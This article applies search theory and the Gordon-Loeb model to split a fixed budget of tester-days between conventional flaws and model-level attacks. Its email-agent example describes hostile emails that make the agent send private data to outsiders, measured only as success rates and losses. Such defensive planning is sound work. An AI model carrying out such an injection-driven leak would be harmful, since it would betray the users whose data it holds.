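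Gordon and Loeb's original model calculates total spending for one information set facing one threat, so it can't divide that spending between two kinds of attack. *Investing in Cybersecurity* comes closer by applying the model separately to 20 information sets at a hypothetical manufacturer. The manufacturer adds $1 million at a time to each set's budget, as long as the next million would save at least that much. A set worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach gets $3 million, while one of the same value with a 20% chance gets $4 million. The riskier set gets less because its first million already cuts the chance of a breach to 10%.

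The manufacturer has no fixed budget, so its total is the sum of these decisions. But a manager with 20 tester-days must stop at 20, even if another day would be worth more than it costs.

### Dividing a fixed number of days

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces the mathematics of dividing a limited search to a US Navy research group that wanted to find hostile submarines efficiently during the Second World War. The searchers had to decide how much effort to put into each area, given the odds that the target was there and the chance of missing it.

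For testing, let A be the most that a company could save by testing for one class of attack. It equals the expected loss from that class multiplied by the share of findings that developers fix. The benefit of spending t tester-days on the class is then:

benefit = A(1 − e^(−kt))

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how quickly testers find the flaws. If k is 0.15, one day of testing achieves about 14% of the possible benefit, five days achieve 53% and ten days 78%.

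*Optimal Allocation of Testing Resources for Modular Software Systems* (Huang, Lo and colleagues, 2002) derives the same curve for ordinary software faults. It assumes that the number of faults found per unit of effort is proportional to the number still hidden, so testers find the same fraction of the remaining faults each day. It also assumes that developers fix every fault immediately. Companies leave many AI findings unfixed, so A includes the share that developers fix.

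The slope of the curve gives the benefit of a little more testing:

marginal benefit = A × k × e^(−kt)

Suppose that, under the current plan, a little more time on conventional flaws would save $9,000 per day, and a little more on model-level attacks would save $4,000 per day. The manager should move time to conventional flaws. As they get more time, their marginal benefit falls, while that of model-level attacks rises. Moving time stops helping when the two are equal. If k is the same for both, and 1 stands for conventional flaws and 2 for model-level attacks, the best split satisfies:

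A₁ × e^(−kt₁) = A₂ × e^(−kt₂)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the difference in days:

t₁ − t₂ = ln(A₁/A₂) / k

For a test of T days in total, conventional flaws therefore get:

t₁ = T/2 + ln(A₁/A₂) / (2k)

The remaining days go to testing for model-level attacks. If the formula gives one class a negative number of days, that class gets none and the other gets all the days. Hong works through the same formula for a target hidden in one of two places, with k equal to 1 and the odds in place of A₁/A₂.

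The method also works for more than two classes. In their first example, Huang and colleagues divided 50,000 units of testing effort among ten software modules, and three modules got none. A module with 59 faults got more than twice as much effort as the module with the most faults, 89, because the 59 faults were harder to find and carried more weight.

### A 20-day example

Suppose a company has 20 tester-days, k is 0.15 for both classes, and A is $300,000 for conventional flaws and $100,000 for model-level attacks. Conventional flaws should get ln(3)/0.15, or 7.3, more days than model-level attacks, which makes the split 13.7 days to 6.3. With that split, more time on either class would save about $5,800 per day. A is three times as large for conventional flaws, but they get only about twice the time because each extra day spent on a class saves less than the day before.

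The decimals matter little. A split of 15 and 5 days would save about $321,000, compared with $323,000 for the best split.

The 7.3-day difference is the same for any test longer than that. In a 40-day test, conventional flaws would get 23.7 days and model-level attacks 16.3. A five-day test should cover only conventional flaws. A manager who doesn't know how long a test will last can spend the first 7.3 days on conventional flaws and divide the remaining time evenly. Hong's earlier paper, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), gives the general rule of putting effort wherever the rate of return is currently highest.

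In a 20-day test, spending every day on conventional flaws is best only if their A is at least e³ (about 20) times the A for model-level attacks. The belief that conventional flaws cause most of the harm is therefore far too weak to justify spending no time on model-level attacks.

The $100,000 estimate may be too low, because attacks on models may go unrecorded more often than conventional ones. If the true figure is five times as high, conventional flaws should get 8.3 days of testing and model-level attacks 11.7. The table shows how much each split would save under the two estimates.

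| Days on conventional flaws | Days on model-level attacks | Saving if model-level A is $100,000 | Saving if model-level A is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $285,000 | $285,000 |
| 13.7 | 6.3 | $323,000 | $568,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $311,000 | $621,000 |
| 8.3 | 11.7 | $296,000 | $627,000 |
| 0 | 20 | $95,000 | $475,000 |

If the company picks the wrong one of the two calculated splits, it loses 8% or 9% of the possible saving. An even split is within 4% of the best result under either estimate. Ignoring model-level attacks is much riskier, because it loses more than half of the possible saving if the higher estimate is right.

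An even split is also best if the company thinks the two estimates are equally likely. The benefit is proportional to A, so the company can use the average of the two estimates, which is $300,000, the same as the figure for conventional flaws.

Colleagues who disagree about the estimates might prefer to calculate a split from each one and average the splits, which gives 11 days and 9. Averaging the estimates first has a slightly higher expected saving, but Hong shows that averaging the splits can turn out better in practice, because the calculation relies on beliefs that may be wrong. Here, the 11-day split would save more if the lower estimate is right and less if the higher one is.

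### A chatbot and an email agent

The best split can differ greatly between two products from the same company. One might be a chatbot that only answers questions using the company's public web pages, and the other might be an agent that reads employees' email and can send messages. Suppose developers fix 75% of conventional findings and 40% of model-level ones, roughly the rates for APIs and AI products in Cobalt's data. As before, k is 0.15 and each test lasts 20 days.

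| | Public-page chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from conventional flaws | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss from model-level attacks | $15,000 | $600,000 |
| A for conventional flaws | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| A for model-level attacks | $6,000 | $240,000 |
| Days on conventional flaws | 20 | 10.7 |
| Days on model-level attacks | 0 | 9.3 |

Someone who manipulates the chatbot gets a wrong or embarrassing answer but no private data, because the model has none. The website around it has customer accounts and secret keys to protect. A is 25 times larger for conventional flaws than for attacks on the model, which is above the threshold of 20, so all the testing days go to conventional flaws.

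The company might still spend one day testing the chatbot's model. This would reduce the expected saving of $142,500 by only about $400, and the tester might discover that the chatbot can read more than its public pages. That discovery would change the estimates and probably the split.

The email agent has everything an attacker needs to steal data. Model-level attacks cause most of its expected loss, but they get slightly less than half the testing time because developers fix a smaller share of the model-level findings. If developers fixed 75% of both model-level and ordinary software findings, model-level attacks would get 11.4 days.

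### When an attack needs both weaknesses

The split also depends on what developers could change to stop an attack. Suppose the email agent's $600,000 expected loss comes from 1,000 hostile emails a year, of which 2% succeed and cause an average of $30,000 in damage. Of that $30,000, $24,000 comes from the agent sending private data to outsiders and $6,000 from other harm, such as deleted messages. The company could train or replace the model to halve the success rate, or it could stop the agent from emailing anyone outside the company.

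| Change | Successful injections a year | Damage from each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Halve the success rate | 10 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Block email to outsiders | 20 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Both | 10 | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Blocking outside email saves $480,000, compared with $300,000 for halving the success rate. Once the block is in place, halving the success rate saves only another $60,000. Removing a permission reduces losses more than halving the success rate does whenever that permission accounts for more than half the damage.

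A review of the email tool would reveal the missing restriction. A company that counts the whole $600,000 as model-level loss and spends the 9.3 days writing prompts may therefore be doing the wrong work. It would do better to treat reviewing tools and permissions as a third kind of work, with its own A and k.

An agent has only a few tools, so suppose that one day of review achieves 45% of the possible benefit, which makes k 0.6. If developers fix 75% of the permission findings, A for this work is $360,000. The remaining model-level loss is $120,000, and with 40% of findings fixed, A for writing prompts is $48,000. The marginal benefits are then equal when testers spend 13.2 days on other conventional flaws, 5.9 on tools and permissions, and 0.9 on prompts.

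This result holds only if the company is willing to block outside email. If employees need the agent to write to customers, and no narrower limit would work, the $480,000 loss depends mainly on how well the model resists attacks. Writing prompts then deserves much more time, and the earlier split of 10.7 and 9.3 days is a better guide.

### Weak points in the calculation

The formulas are more precise than the numbers a company can put into them. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probability of an attack or its chance of success. Losses are also hard to estimate, particularly for very large breaches. A range of estimates, as in the 20-day example, is more useful than a single guess. No class should get an estimate of zero without a good reason, because the formula would then give it no time, however long the test.

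Testers can estimate k from their own records. If they found ten flaws in the first five days of a test and five in the next five, the rate halved in five days, so k is about 0.14. Counts this small make the estimate very uncertain, and it is also wrong if later flaws do more damage than earlier ones.

k may also differ between the two classes. In the 20-day example, where A is $300,000 for conventional flaws and $100,000 for model-level attacks, testing for model-level attacks gets 6.3 days if k is 0.15 for both. If its k doubles to 0.3, it gets 5.8 days, because testers finish most of the useful work sooner. If its k falls to 0.05, it gets only 4 days, because each day achieves so little. A manager therefore can't assume that slow testing needs more time.

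The exponential curve itself may be wrong. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tracked an AI agent based on Claude Code as it searched several applications for flaws, three times each. On average, the agent kept finding real flaws at a roughly steady rate, though in one run on one application it found fewer new flaws in the later stages while false alarms rose quickly. If returns never diminished, the company should put all its testing time into whichever class of flaw yields more value per day. But the early part of an exponential curve is also nearly straight, so the rate might have fallen in a longer search.

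*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) instead uses a power law, in which the rate of discovery falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so some flaws turn up only after a very long search. Suppose the rate falls with the square root of time, and testing for conventional flaws yields three times as much value as testing for model-level attacks after the same number of days. Conventional flaws would then get 18 of the 20 days and model-level attacks 2. No class would get zero, because the first minutes of testing are extremely productive under a power law.

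Attackers also respond to defences, which Gordon and Loeb left out of their model. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest. The defender's best investment may then be as high as the entire potential loss, far above the 37% limit. It can also jump from zero to the maximum as the system's initial vulnerability changes. Similarly, fixing conventional flaws may push attackers towards the model, which could raise the A for model-level attacks.

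Attacks may also come in bursts, for example after a researcher publishes a working injection. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to cover these bursts. A split based on last year's average loss could be out of date within days of an injection being published, so the company should recalculate when attackers' methods change as well as when it adds a tool.

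Finally, one repair can protect against both kinds of attack. For example, narrowing a database account's permissions limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password or a hijacked agent. Gordon and Loeb say they did not model investments that protect several information sets at once. In the 20-day example, suppose the A for model-level attacks is $500,000, but repairs found through conventional testing would also deliver $100,000 of that saving. Moving this amount to the conventional side makes both figures $400,000, and the best split changes from 8.3 and 11.7 days to ten days each.
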